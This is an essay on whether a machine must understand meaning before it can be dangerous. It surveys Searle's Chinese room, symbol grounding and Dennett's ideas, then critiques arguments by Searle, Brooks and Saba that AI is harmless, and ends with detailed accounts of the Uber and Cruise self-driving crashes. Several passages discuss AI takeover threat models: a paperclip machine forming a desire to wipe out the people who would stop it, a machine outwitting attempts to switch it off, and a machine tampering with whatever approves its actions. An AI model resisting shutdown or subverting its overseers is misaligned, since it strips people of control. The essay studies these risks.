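# Must a machine understand meaning before it can be dangerous?

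## What "understanding" and "danger" mean in this question

Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a machine must understand anything before it can threaten people. Some hold that a computer that grasps no meanings and has no concept of a person cannot be a threat by itself. Others hold that a machine needs only competence at some task and the power to act to cause harm, and that a lack of understanding makes such a machine more dangerous. Part of the dispute belongs to the philosophy of mind, where much of it goes back to a thought experiment in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). The rest is an engineering question about what to let a machine do. Some of the disagreement arises only because people on both sides use "understand" and "dangerous" in several senses.

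The Roomba, a household floor-cleaning robot weighing a few kilograms, is a simple test case. It comes out on a schedule, slows down near obstacles, turns away from them and avoids falling down stairs. When an acoustic sensor in its suction system detects rattling dirt, the robot circles the spot until the rattling drops below a set threshold. Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba, describes this behavior in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) and offers the robot as one reason to stop worrying about malevolent AI. The Roomba has no category for people, so it treats a person in its path as another obstacle.

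Suppose an engineer installs the same control program in a two-tonne vehicle and scales up the speed. A four-kilogram robot moving at 0.3 metres per second carries about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy (half the mass times the square of the speed), too little to bruise a shin. A two-tonne vehicle moving at ten metres per second carries 100,000 joules. The program still slows down near obstacles, but it starts at a distance that suits a small robot, and the vehicle needs roughly seven metres to stop even under hard braking. The program also still treats a child the same as a sofa. The vehicle can therefore kill someone, even though it understands no more than the vacuum cleaner did.

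The engineer changed the actuator, the part through which a system changes the world. In this case it is a motor, but in other systems it could be a trading account or a network connection. Anyone who then allows the vehicle onto a public road also changes its authority, meaning what people permit and equip a system to do without approving each act. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has warned against giving machines more authority than their competence warrants. The program remained a narrow system, competent in only one kind of task, whereas general intelligence is competence across most of the tasks people can do, including unfamiliar ones.

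An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting and observing the results, so even the Roomba is a simple agent. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce text of its own. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers remain deeply divided over whether language models understand what they produce. The division has a lot to do with what each side means by "understand."

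### Searle's room and conscious understanding

Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could use stored information about restaurants to print the answer a person would give. Enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story. Searle called their position "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and tried to refute it by imagining himself in the computer's role.

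Searle imagines that he is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what shapes to pass back in response to the shapes he receives. He does not know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third a set of questions, or that they call the rules "the program" and the shapes he returns "answers".

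Searle imagines that the programmers write the rules so well, and that he eventually follows them so well, that nobody outside the room can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, and to the people outside, both sets of answers are equally good. But he understands the English word "hamburger", while in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle follows another. Searle concludes that no computer comes to understand Chinese merely by running the program, because he has done everything the computer does without understanding any Chinese.

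The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that running it is enough to make anything understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows that strong AI is false. People often read this conclusion too broadly. Searle denied only that running a program is ever enough by itself for understanding. He thought that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines, and he left open whether some other chemistry might do what neurons do.

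Many critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and, Searle argued, still understand no Chinese. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block disagreed. They argued that the memorised program would amount to a second mind in the same head, so the English speaker's ignorance of Chinese would show nothing about that second mind.

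Another objection bears more directly on danger. Some critics said that if the computer were put inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to act, it would come to understand what its symbols stand for. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out drive the motors in the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching shapes. Whether or not this argument about understanding succeeds, the robot can move, and its arm could strike a bystander without the man inside ever learning that there was an arm or a bystander.

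The idea of conscious understanding comes from Searle's Chinese room. It means grasping a meaning the way a person does, with awareness of what the words or symbols are about. In 1980 Searle wrote about understanding and about intentionality, the philosophers' term for a mental state's being about something. He tied both to consciousness in later work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that the original argument does not directly support this step. Someone who rejects it can hold that a program might produce understanding without any experience.

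### Symbols and the things they stand for

Another worry about the room is that its symbols aren't connected to anything outside it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself, rather than getting it from the people who read them. His example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar symbols with other unfamiliar symbols, so the learner goes from entry to entry without finding out what any of them mean. A codebreaker who already speaks one language might eventually decipher them, but Harnad thought someone learning a first language this way never could. He took a machine that only manipulates symbols to be in the same position as the first-language learner.

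Symbol grounding is the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world that it stands for. Harnad proposed to build it from the bottom up. To ground the symbol "horse", a system first needs something like a copy of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, which lets it judge how alike two views are. It then needs a detector for the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse with them. The name "horse" attaches to whatever the detector picks out, and the system can combine grounded names to describe things it has never encountered.

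Grounding requires less than conscious understanding does. If an engineer connects a car's camera to a pedestrian detector, the label "pedestrian" will depend on actual pedestrians, whether or not anything in the car is aware of them. Harnad did not think such labels were enough for meaning. He called a set of them "an inert taxonomy" until a system could combine them into statements.

### Competence without comprehension

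In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett asked how much a system can do while understanding nothing. Before electronic machines existed, "computers" were people, many of them women with mathematics degrees, who did scientific and engineering calculations and knew what arithmetic was. Alan Turing showed that a machine could do arithmetic perfectly by following simple instructions, without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett saw the same pattern in natural selection, which produces excellent designs with no designer who understands them. He called this "competence without comprehension", meaning doing a task well without knowing what one is doing or why.

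One of his examples from nature is the cuckoo chick, which hatches in another bird's nest and kills the host's unhatched young by pushing the eggs over the side. The chick has a good reason to do this, because it leaves more food for itself, but it doesn't understand that reason.

Searle agrees with Dennett up to this point. In a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, Searle described a "Chess Room" in which a man who does not know how to play chess wins games by looking up meaningless symbols in a rule book. He was willing to assume that computers would one day do everything Kurzweil predicted. Searle and Dennett disagree about what comprehension is. Searle thinks no amount of performance adds up to it. Dennett told Big Think that comprehension is an effect of many competences and not their source, and he argued in the 2009 paper that it comes in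 degrees. He thought that as a device becomes more competent, it is less and less convincing to insist that it comprehends nothing.

Functional understanding is the sense that fits Dennett's side. A system has it to the extent that its internal states track how things are and it uses those states to predict and act well, whether or not it experiences anything. A car that registers a cyclist, predicts that she will swerve round a parked van and brakes in time has some functional understanding of cyclists. It would have less if it registered her but predicted nothing. Yildirim and Paul use the term "instrumental knowledge" for something close to this in language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what they mean as statistical connections that support useful predictions but fall short of the grounded, conceptual understanding that people have.

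A system can have functional understanding without grounding. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, kept track of the board and looked many moves ahead, but nothing tied its symbols to physical chess pieces. Searle remarked that the same symbols could have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

### Four senses of danger

The meaning of "dangerous" varies just as much. In the weakest sense, a machine is dangerous if its operation can cause harm at all, as with a crane that has a worn cable.

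Choosing a harmful act takes more, because the machine needs alternatives and a procedure for selecting among them. Deep Blue again shows how little this requires. It examined about 200 million positions a second, scored each final position by how favourable it was, and selected the move that led to the highest score. If engineers used a similar procedure to set the valves in a chemical plant, and scored each setting by output alone, it might select one that poisoned the neighbourhood. The harm would result from the machine's choice even though the score didn't measure harm.

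To intend harm is to aim at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer can have intentions. Searle held that a genuine mental state must be at least potentially conscious, and that a written sentence or a computer's state is about something only because somebody interprets it that way. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues on other grounds that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intention that would give their words literal meaning. Dennett, who was far more permissive, thought we may attribute beliefs and purposes to anything whose behaviour those attributions help us predict, and that we attribute them to people on the same basis.

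Finally, a machine might cause a catastrophe that people cannot stop. This adds scale and irreversibility but does not require intention, because a disaster can become unstoppable without anyone or anything having aimed at it. Intention is also not enough to cause a catastrophe, since a malevolent program with no actuators could do very little.

### One sentence, twelve claims

"A machine must understand before it is dangerous" therefore makes a different claim for each combination of an understanding and a danger.

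| Before a machine can … | conscious understanding | symbol grounding | functional understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| cause harm at all | it must be aware of what its symbols mean | its symbols must connect to real things | it must track its surroundings and predict what happens next |
| choose a harmful act | it must be aware of what its options are | its labels for the options must connect to real acts | it must predict the options' results well enough to rank them |
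| intend harm | it must be aware of what an injury is | its symbol for injury must connect to real injuries | it must track whether people are injured and steer towards that |
| cause a catastrophe that people cannot stop | it must be aware of people and of what they are trying to do | its symbols for people and off-switches must connect to real ones | it must predict countermeasures well enough to get past them |

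The claim in the top left corner is false. The converted vacuum cleaner is a counterexample, and so is every industrial accident in which a machine without awareness has crushed someone. Searle's robot would be another if its arm hit someone.

The claim is plausible two rows further down the same column. Intending an injury seems to require some idea of what an injury is. And if Searle is right that genuine intentions must be at least potentially conscious, a machine that could never be conscious cannot intend anything, including an injury. Dennett would have rejected Searle's premise. If the best way to predict a machine's next move were to suppose that it was trying to hurt someone, he would have said that it intended to, and that no further fact was needed to make this true.

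## The argument that a machine must understand before it can threaten anyone

People who think danger requires understanding accept that a machine without awareness can crush someone, but they argue that it could not turn on people of its own accord. John Searle argued in October 2014 that computers will not do this because they have no motives. A month later Rodney Brooks argued that machines lack the abilities this would require and will probably lack them for centuries. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the computer scientist Walid Saba argued that such models cannot carry out a harmful plan because they cannot tell what is true.

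Searle and Brooks wrote during a public debate over *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines more intelligent than people and the risks they would bring. Much of the later disagreement is about whether Searle's and Brooks's arguments apply to the danger Bostrom described.

### Searle: a computer has no motives

Searle reviewed Bostrom's book for The New York Review of Books of October 9, 2014, together with Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution*. He called the review "What Your Computer Can't Know". Its argument against Bostrom comes to this:

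1. A motive is real only if the thing that has it is conscious.
2. A computer is not conscious, however well its program imitates a conscious being.
3. So a computer has no real motives.
4. A machine can set out on its own to destroy people only if it has a real motive for doing so.
5. So superintelligent computers will not set out on their own to destroy people.

Searle defended premise 2 with a distinction that his 1980 paper on the Chinese room had not relied on. As The Hedgehog Review (2014) summarises it, mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks, while money and marriage depend on people's attitudes. Searle called money and marriage "observer-relative" and said the same of the computation in machines. When a person adds 2 and 2 to get 4, the adding really happens in that person's mind, but all that really happens in a pocket calculator is a series of electrical changes, which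 count as addition because somebody interprets them that way. If a computer's calculations exist only through a user's interpretation, they can hardly amount to a desire of the computer's own.

*Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), a blog post about the review, calls the point a semantic quibble. It asks who would care what people called the activity in a machine's circuits if the machine could argue with Searle about whether it was intelligent. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Peter Levine raises a different objection on behalf of Searle's critics, that consciousness may arise once information processing becomes complex enough. Levine doubts this because a mouse can feel fear and desire and his laptop apparently can't, which suggests that consciousness isn't a by-product of advanced processing.

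Even if Searle is right about all of this, little about danger follows from premise 2. He accepted that the electrical changes in a machine are real whether or not anyone interprets them. If those changes drive a motor, its motion is equally real. Observer-relative things can also do harm. For example, money exists only because people treat it as money, but losing it can ruin a family.

Searle's comparison with a heart has the same weakness. He said that a computer model of a heart is not a heart, because it pumps no blood, and that a computer model of a brain likewise creates no consciousness. But the model heart pumps nothing because nobody has connected it to a pump. Even if simulating a brain can never produce consciousness, a computer that calculates how to steer a car will steer it once an engineer connects the computer to an actuator on the steering.

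The argument therefore depends on premise 4, which Searle knew people would attack. He agreed that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes. If a computer can fly an aeroplane, drive a car or win at chess, it doesn't matter whether it is conscious. He thought a malicious superintelligence was different because its malice would have to be real. He was right about malice, but a computer that can fly an aeroplane without being conscious can also crash it, and the passengers are in danger whether or not the computer is malicious.

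Bill Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Computers that drive cars already endanger people, he wrote, which is why Google had put so much effort into making its self-driving cars safe. He expected far greater danger from computers that could run the whole world economy and keep everyone company. Without any malice, a machine might deceive itself about what it observes or tamper with whatever approves its actions, for example by altering the people whose approval it is meant to earn. He also expected people to use such machines to compete with one another, and to be careless about the risks while competing.

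Hibbard was a little unfair to one passage he quoted. Searle wrote that if the inner processes are wrong, the resulting behaviour is irrelevant, but he was discussing how to build an artificial brain, and behaviour is a poor test of whether someone has built a conscious one. Hibbard's objection does hold against Searle's conclusion about danger, because a machine's danger depends on its behaviour.

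The philosopher David Chalmers separated the question of danger from the question of understanding by proposing to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. He argued that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly intelligent or conscious. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum quoted this passage in response to *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022), a post asking what other members made of Searle's review. Bostrom also set the question of understanding aside, in a footnote to *Superintelligence* that makes no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine could have "true intentionality". He thought that it could, contrary to Searle, but that this seemed irrelevant to his concerns. Rob Bensinger points to the footnote in *Brooks and Searle on AI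 volition and timelines*, a reply he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and says that Searle's review never mentions it.

### Killing without a motive

Searle excluded one kind of killer robot from his conclusion. He said it is easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every recognisable human in sight. Such a robot would find and kill people even though, on his view, it would have no motive, because it is only a computer with weapons attached.

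This concession is awkward for Searle because it means that a machine can hunt people without wanting anything. He can reply that somebody has to want it, and that in his example the programmer does. The words "all by themselves" in his conclusion rely on this point. He would say that without a malicious programmer, nothing directs the robots against people.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Olle Häggström tries to show that a program can acquire such a direction without anyone supplying it. He rejects the Chinese room argument but accepts it for the sake of discussion. Searle had admitted that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a program would contain structures that function like beliefs and desires, even if it had no real ones. Häggström calls these structures "z-beliefs" and "z-desires",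 where z stands for "zombie", the philosophers' word for something that behaves like a conscious person but experiences nothing.

A woman can form new desires, such as a desire for Manchester United to win the league or a desire to wipe out humanity. A computer duplicate that matches her behaviour completely can form the corresponding z-desires and act on them as she would. Häggström concludes that Searle must either accept this or withdraw his admission that such a duplicate is possible.

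Häggström gives computer chess as an example for readers who find the duplicate far-fetched. Like Deep Blue, a modern chess program scores the positions that its moves could lead to. The scoring formula has many adjustable numbers, which the program tunes by playing many fast games against versions of itself and keeping the changes that seem to win. It might end up giving high scores to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. It has formed a z-desire about rooks, which affects the opponent in the same way a desire would.

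Häggström applies this to Bostrom's favourite example, a superintelligent machine programmed to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine works out that people will try to stop it from turning the Milky Way into paperclips, and it forms a z-desire to wipe them out, though nobody programmed it to kill. If a chess program can adopt an intermediate aim that its programmers did not foresee, Häggström sees no reason why the paperclip machine could not.

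The chess program does this inside a game with fixed rules, where it can see every piece. Defeating people in the real world would take far more ability, and the example doesn't show that any machine has it or will have it. But this objection is about ability, and Searle meant premise 4 to rule out the danger however able the machine became.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "set out on its own" means. If it means acting from a real intention, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't rule out a computer killing everyone without intending to. If it means selecting actions that lead to people's deaths when no person chose that outcome, Häggström's chess program shows how a machine could do that without a motive. Searle needs the first meaning to make the premise true and the second to make the conclusion reassuring.

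### Brooks: malevolence is centuries away

Brooks's essay for Robohub relies on engineering where Searle relied on the nature of minds. He doubted that brains and computers are the same thing, but he did not say that a machine could never have intentions. He even suggested that the Roomba might have more volition than any other robot then in existence, since most others repeated a fixed routine or had a human operator. His argument runs:

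1. A successfully malevolent AI would need an intention to harm people, a direct understanding of the world, and an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them. It would also need hands or other tools that could out-manipulate theirs.
2. Machine learning does not supply these things, and more computing power will not turn it into something that does.
3. Supplying them will take thousands of scientists and engineers and, most likely, centuries.
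4. So it is a mistake to worry about malevolent AI now.

Brooks supported premise 2 with the example of a program that learns to pick out cats in videos. The program has a category that correlates with cats, but it doesn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It can't explain how it identifies a cat or work out what would follow if it were wrong. Learning the category also doesn't make it want anything. Brooks was describing the machine learning of 2014, so his premise needs to be checked again for each new kind of system. Whether later language models have learned more than correlations is an empirical question.

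Brooks used flight as an analogy for premise 3. People had built winged aircraft for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers helped, but the researchers first had to work out the mathematics of stalling wings. Brooks expected that giving machines intentions would be much harder. He thought that, with spectacular luck, there might be AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

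Bensinger, replying for MIRI, disputes premise 1. He accused Brooks and Searle of arguing against a film plot, in which an AI becomes increasingly human until it acquires pride or resentment and rebels. In the case that interests Bostrom, a machine becomes better at planning and testing predictions, and people keep improving it because those abilities are valuable. The machine then carries out whatever actions its planning procedure ranks highest, and it may treat people as a resource or an obstacle without hating them. Bensinger compares it to an invasive species, which can drive its competitors to extinction simply by being better at taking limited food or space. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a similar answer to Brooks and others. He was worried about machines making high-quality decisions in pursuit of a goal that people had specified badly, and this worry did not depend on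 the machines being conscious.

Brooks's essay doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't cover dangerous machines that aren't malevolent. The title calls AI "a tool, not a threat", but the argument concerns only AI that is "intentionally evil". Brooks knew that robots can hurt people by accident. He describes Baxter, a factory robot from his company Rethink Robotics, which stops moving forward and backs off when it detects that it has hit a person. Baxter needs this response because its moving arm can injure someone.

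Premise 3 has drawn separate criticism. Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from the amateurs', and both tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. Sotala found it curious that Brooks then made a confident forecast of his own. Sotala replied that if nobody knows, human-level AI might come soon or take a long time, and people should not be sure of either.

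Bensinger added that Bostrom had never claimed human-level AI was close. In a 2013 survey, the most cited AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs by 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2070. Bostrom thought the researchers gave too little weight to later dates. He wanted safety research to start early because making such a machine safe might take longer than building it. Bensinger wrote that learning the machine was 200 years away would be little comfort if a safe one was 250 years away. Even if Brooks is right that it will take centuries, that affects how long people have to prepare and is irrelevant to whether a machine must be malevolent to be dangerous.

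### Saba: a planner must know what is true

Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post on the Communications of the ACM blog, tries to prove that language models are harmless. He is no sceptic about their performance, which he calls a monumental achievement. "Aunt Edna" is his name for an ordinary person with common sense whom the news about AI has frightened. He reassures her as follows:

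1. An entity is dangerous only if it can decide on a harmful goal and devise a plan to achieve it.
2. A plan consists of subgoals, which the entity has to achieve in turn.
3. Before it moves on from one subgoal to the next, it must know that it has achieved the first.
4. To know that, it must know what is true now that was not true before.
5. Language models cannot decide what is true and what is not.
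6. So language models are not dangerous.

Premise 1 narrows the subject. Saba sets aside natural disasters and any harm people do by misusing a thing, such as a knife or nuclear energy. He also distinguishes being dangerous from being "something that can cause damage or harm", which excludes accidents. He accepts that people may come to harm by believing everything a language model tells them, but he blames their gullibility. He then concludes by telling Aunt Edna that language models "can never be harmful". His premises don't support that conclusion, because they show at most that a language model cannot plan to do harm, and he has already set aside the other ways of doing harm.

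Premise 3 is too strong even for plans. A garden sprinkler controller may open one valve for ten minutes, close it and open the next, with no way to detect whether any water came out. If a pipe has burst, the controller will still run the whole sequence and flood the cellar. Many plans work without checking as long as each step usually succeeds.

Most difficult plans do need checks, though, so it matters what "know" means in premises 3 and 4. Saba says that people have beliefs, desires and intentions and can reflect on what they believe, and that an entity must have such mental states before it can decide to do harm. If knowing requires all of that, a thermostat refutes premise 3. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees. As the room warms up, the electrical resistance of a sensor changes, and a circuit switches off the heater when the resistance reaches the value that corresponds to 20 degrees.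 The thermostat has detected that the room has reached the target and acted on it without contemplating anything.

A chess program makes a more complicated check. A position is checkmate if the king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. The program tries each legal move and sees whether the king is still under attack afterwards. Unless the code has a bug, it always correctly decides whether the statement "this is checkmate" is true. Baxter does something similar with a real object. If it is carrying a part to a box and loses the part on the way, it stops. The robot's plan has subgoals, and it checks that an earlier subgoal is still met before it continues.

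Saba could answer that an engineer chose each of these checks in advance, while a plan to wipe out humanity would include subgoals that no engineer had foreseen or installed a sensor for. This argument is better than the one he gave because it depends on the range of situations a machine can check rather than on whether the machine has beliefs. It replaces premise 5 with the claim that language models cannot reliably detect whether an unfamiliar subgoal has succeeded, which experiments can test.

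Saba's own case for premise 5 doesn't settle the matter either. He says that language models take in text without being able to decide which fragments of it are true, but that is a problem about judging other people's statements. A program that has just tried to delete a file can check with the operating system whether the file still exists. It might be very good at this even if it is very bad at deciding which of two historians is right. Saba also calls language models "passive". A model that only produces text can't see the results, but it can if an engineer connects it to a computer and feeds the results back.

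If the checks only need to be reliable enough, the length of the plan matters. Suppose a plan has n independent steps, and the machine gets each one right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake. The plan then succeeds with probability p to the power n. With 20 steps, it succeeds about 36 per cent of the time if p is 95 per cent, and about 82 per cent if p is 99 per cent. A machine that could notice its mistakes and try again would do better. Saba's premise that language models cannot track the truth at all would, if true, rule out danger from planning. If they can track it imperfectly, long plans will often fail, though less often as the models improve.

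### Where understanding is still needed

One of Brooks's requirements, that a machine must understand people well enough to outwit them, applies even to a machine without malice. If people are trying to switch it off, it has to predict what they will do next to keep running. Bostrom's paperclip machine must also predict people's actions, since it acts against them only because it expects them to interfere. The critics therefore assume that the machines they worry about most have a good deal of functional understanding, though not that they are conscious. Saba's requirement that a planner must know how it is progressing also calls for functional understanding, if "know" means "detect".

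Consciousness could still matter if a machine needed it to have these abilities. Bensinger conceded in the MIRI reply that nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows what consciousness does for people or what it is a side effect of. Perhaps only a conscious machine could match people at planning or at modelling other minds. Someone who believes this has a real argument that unconscious computers will never outwit us, though it would be refuted if one did. But Searle cannot make this argument, because he accepted that an unconscious program might duplicate everything a brain does outwardly.

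The argument also offers little lasting comfort, because if planning at that level did require consciousness and engineers then built a conscious machine, its plans could be just as dangerous. Bensinger compares the case to bears. People can predict what a bear is likely to do without knowing whether it is conscious, and finding out would affect how they ought to treat the bear more than how they protect themselves from it.

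Searle's view is more useful for deciding who is to blame. If computers want nothing, any motives behind the harm they do belong to people. Levine drew this lesson from the review and urged readers to concentrate on the evil results of human behaviour, such as climate change and terrorism. Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the Hedgehog Review article, agreed with Searle that computers have no psychological reality, but he thought people were already creating a danger by treating them as agents with beliefs and desires.

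Floridi, whose book Searle had reviewed alongside Bostrom's, agreed that digital systems cannot think or know. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that ordinary devices "no cleverer than a toaster" outperform people at more and more tasks, largely because people have adapted the world to suit the devices. He thought the pressing problem was what these adapted environments gradually enable the devices to do. In his published reply, Searle discussed the nature of information and how much of Floridi's theory came from Alan Turing, but did not mention this point.

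## Vehicles that harm people because they lack a concept

A self-driving car can kill a pedestrian without having a motive. Its software must identify what is on the road and predict where each thing will go next, and an error in either can make the car hit someone. Investigators have traced two such errors in detail, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. Driverless fleets have since covered enough miles that researchers can compare them with human drivers and ask how much a missing concept matters over millions of miles as well as in a single crash.

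### From the sensors to the brakes

The car in the Tempe crash was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the system in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a lidar unit, which measures distance with laser light, along with eight radars and eleven cameras. The software used their data to detect objects, calculate each one's speed and heading, and classify it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other".

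The software used the category to predict what the object would do. For example, it generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It combined this goal with the vehicle's earlier positions to predict a path. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed speed or steered away.

These categories were the program's closest equivalent to concepts because they carried its general assumptions about how each kind of thing behaves. If the program assigns an object the wrong category, it also assumes the wrong goal for that object and predicts the wrong path, so the car avoids a place where nobody is going to be. Weapons that recognise targets rely on a similar sequence of steps that ends in an attack.

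### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of March 18, 2018, the Volvo was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman began walking across the road ahead of it, pushing a bicycle. The nearest crosswalk was more than 100 metres further on. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. NTSB investigators reconstructed how the software classified her after that.

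| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | staying still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | staying still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | staying still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
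| 1.5 | other | staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough, the software gave the "vehicle" or "bicycle" the goal of following traffic and predicted that it would travel up the next lane. The woman was walking across the lanes the whole time, which neither prediction allowed for.

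The software never labelled her a pedestrian. That label would have been of limited help, because the program assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not at a crosswalk. To predict that such a pedestrian would cross, it had to extrapolate from their observed movement, which it could do only while their label stayed the same.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk, but nobody had put that knowledge into the program. Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. The company's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

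The wrong predictions used up the time the car had to stop. By calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was a little under 50 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the crash. It could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the crash, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact.

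The next failures had little to do with concepts. The software now correctly predicted a collision, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software calculated that the maximum braking it was allowed could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

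Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar and Uber's could interfere and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. In the simulations, Volvo's system avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It was only a driver aid, with far narrower capabilities than the Uber system that had replaced it.

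The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to make up for these gaps, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. When police re-enacted the scene at night, an officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing causes Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, and its lack of adequate measures against the complacency that sets in when people supervise automation. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked the video from inside the cars. The board also cited Arizona's lax supervision of testing and the pedestrian's crossing, which methamphetamine may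 have affected.

The software's authority was formally limited because a person was meant to take over in an emergency, but it had full control of a two-tonne vehicle during the critical seconds. It was a narrow system with some functional understanding of traffic, and that control was enough for it to kill someone.

### San Francisco: a collision of the wrong kind

In the second case, the software had the right category. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car (IoT World Today, *Cruise under DOJ investigation following published report on self driving taxi accident*). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to Luu's notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, it then started moving again with the woman stuck underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). She survived with serious injuries.

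Cruise had commissioned that report on its own conduct and a separate technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. In a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024) notes that the public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had by then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part, it said, because the company had not disclosed the dragging when they met the morning after the crash.

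According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan until they collided. After the Cruise car hit her, its software wrongly classified the event as a side-impact collision, so the car pulled over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three failures behind this: the software lost track of where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's position.

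Pulling over is usually sensible after a sideswipe, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard, but here it was terrible because a person was under the car. The software had been tracking her moments earlier, but after the impact it didn't infer that she must still be nearby. In Tempe, the software also failed to connect a person's earlier and later positions, but there it was because its label for the person had changed.

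The Cruise car also had more authority than Uber's. Nobody was inside, and nobody had to approve the decision to drive on after a collision. Dennett warned about this kind of excess authority. The car also chose a harmful act, since it could have made an emergency stop instead.

### Mitchell's barrier of meaning

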